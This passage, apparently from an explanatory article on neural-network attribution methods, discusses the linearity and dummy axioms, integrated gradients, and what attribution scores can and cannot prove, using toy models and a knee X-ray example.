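Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom and build attributions for complex models from attributions for very simple ones. In their introductory version for two features, each feature's score is the model's average output over all values of the other feature. For model o at (1, 1), the butterfly gets 1 and the leaf gets ½, the average of o as the butterfly's value varies between 0 and 1. Without the dummy axiom, a feature that the model ignores can again receive credit.

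### What a score proves

Axioms rule out only the errors they describe. The path around the square satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and still gives the butterfly a negative score. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the method, but not those of the data or the network. This example shows that it doesn't rule out all artifacts of the method either.

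The dummy axiom does let the engineer with the knee X-ray draw one firm conclusion. If integrated gradients, calculated exactly, give the hospital tag a non-zero score, the network's output must depend on the tag for at least some inputs. As the model G shows, those inputs may be X-rays with faded tags that no hospital produces. A score of zero doesn't prove that the output doesn't depend on the tag, since x₂ scored zero in min(x₁, x₂) even though setting it to zero removed the whole output. To find out whether a real tag changes the diagnosis, she still has to run the network on X-rays with and without it.
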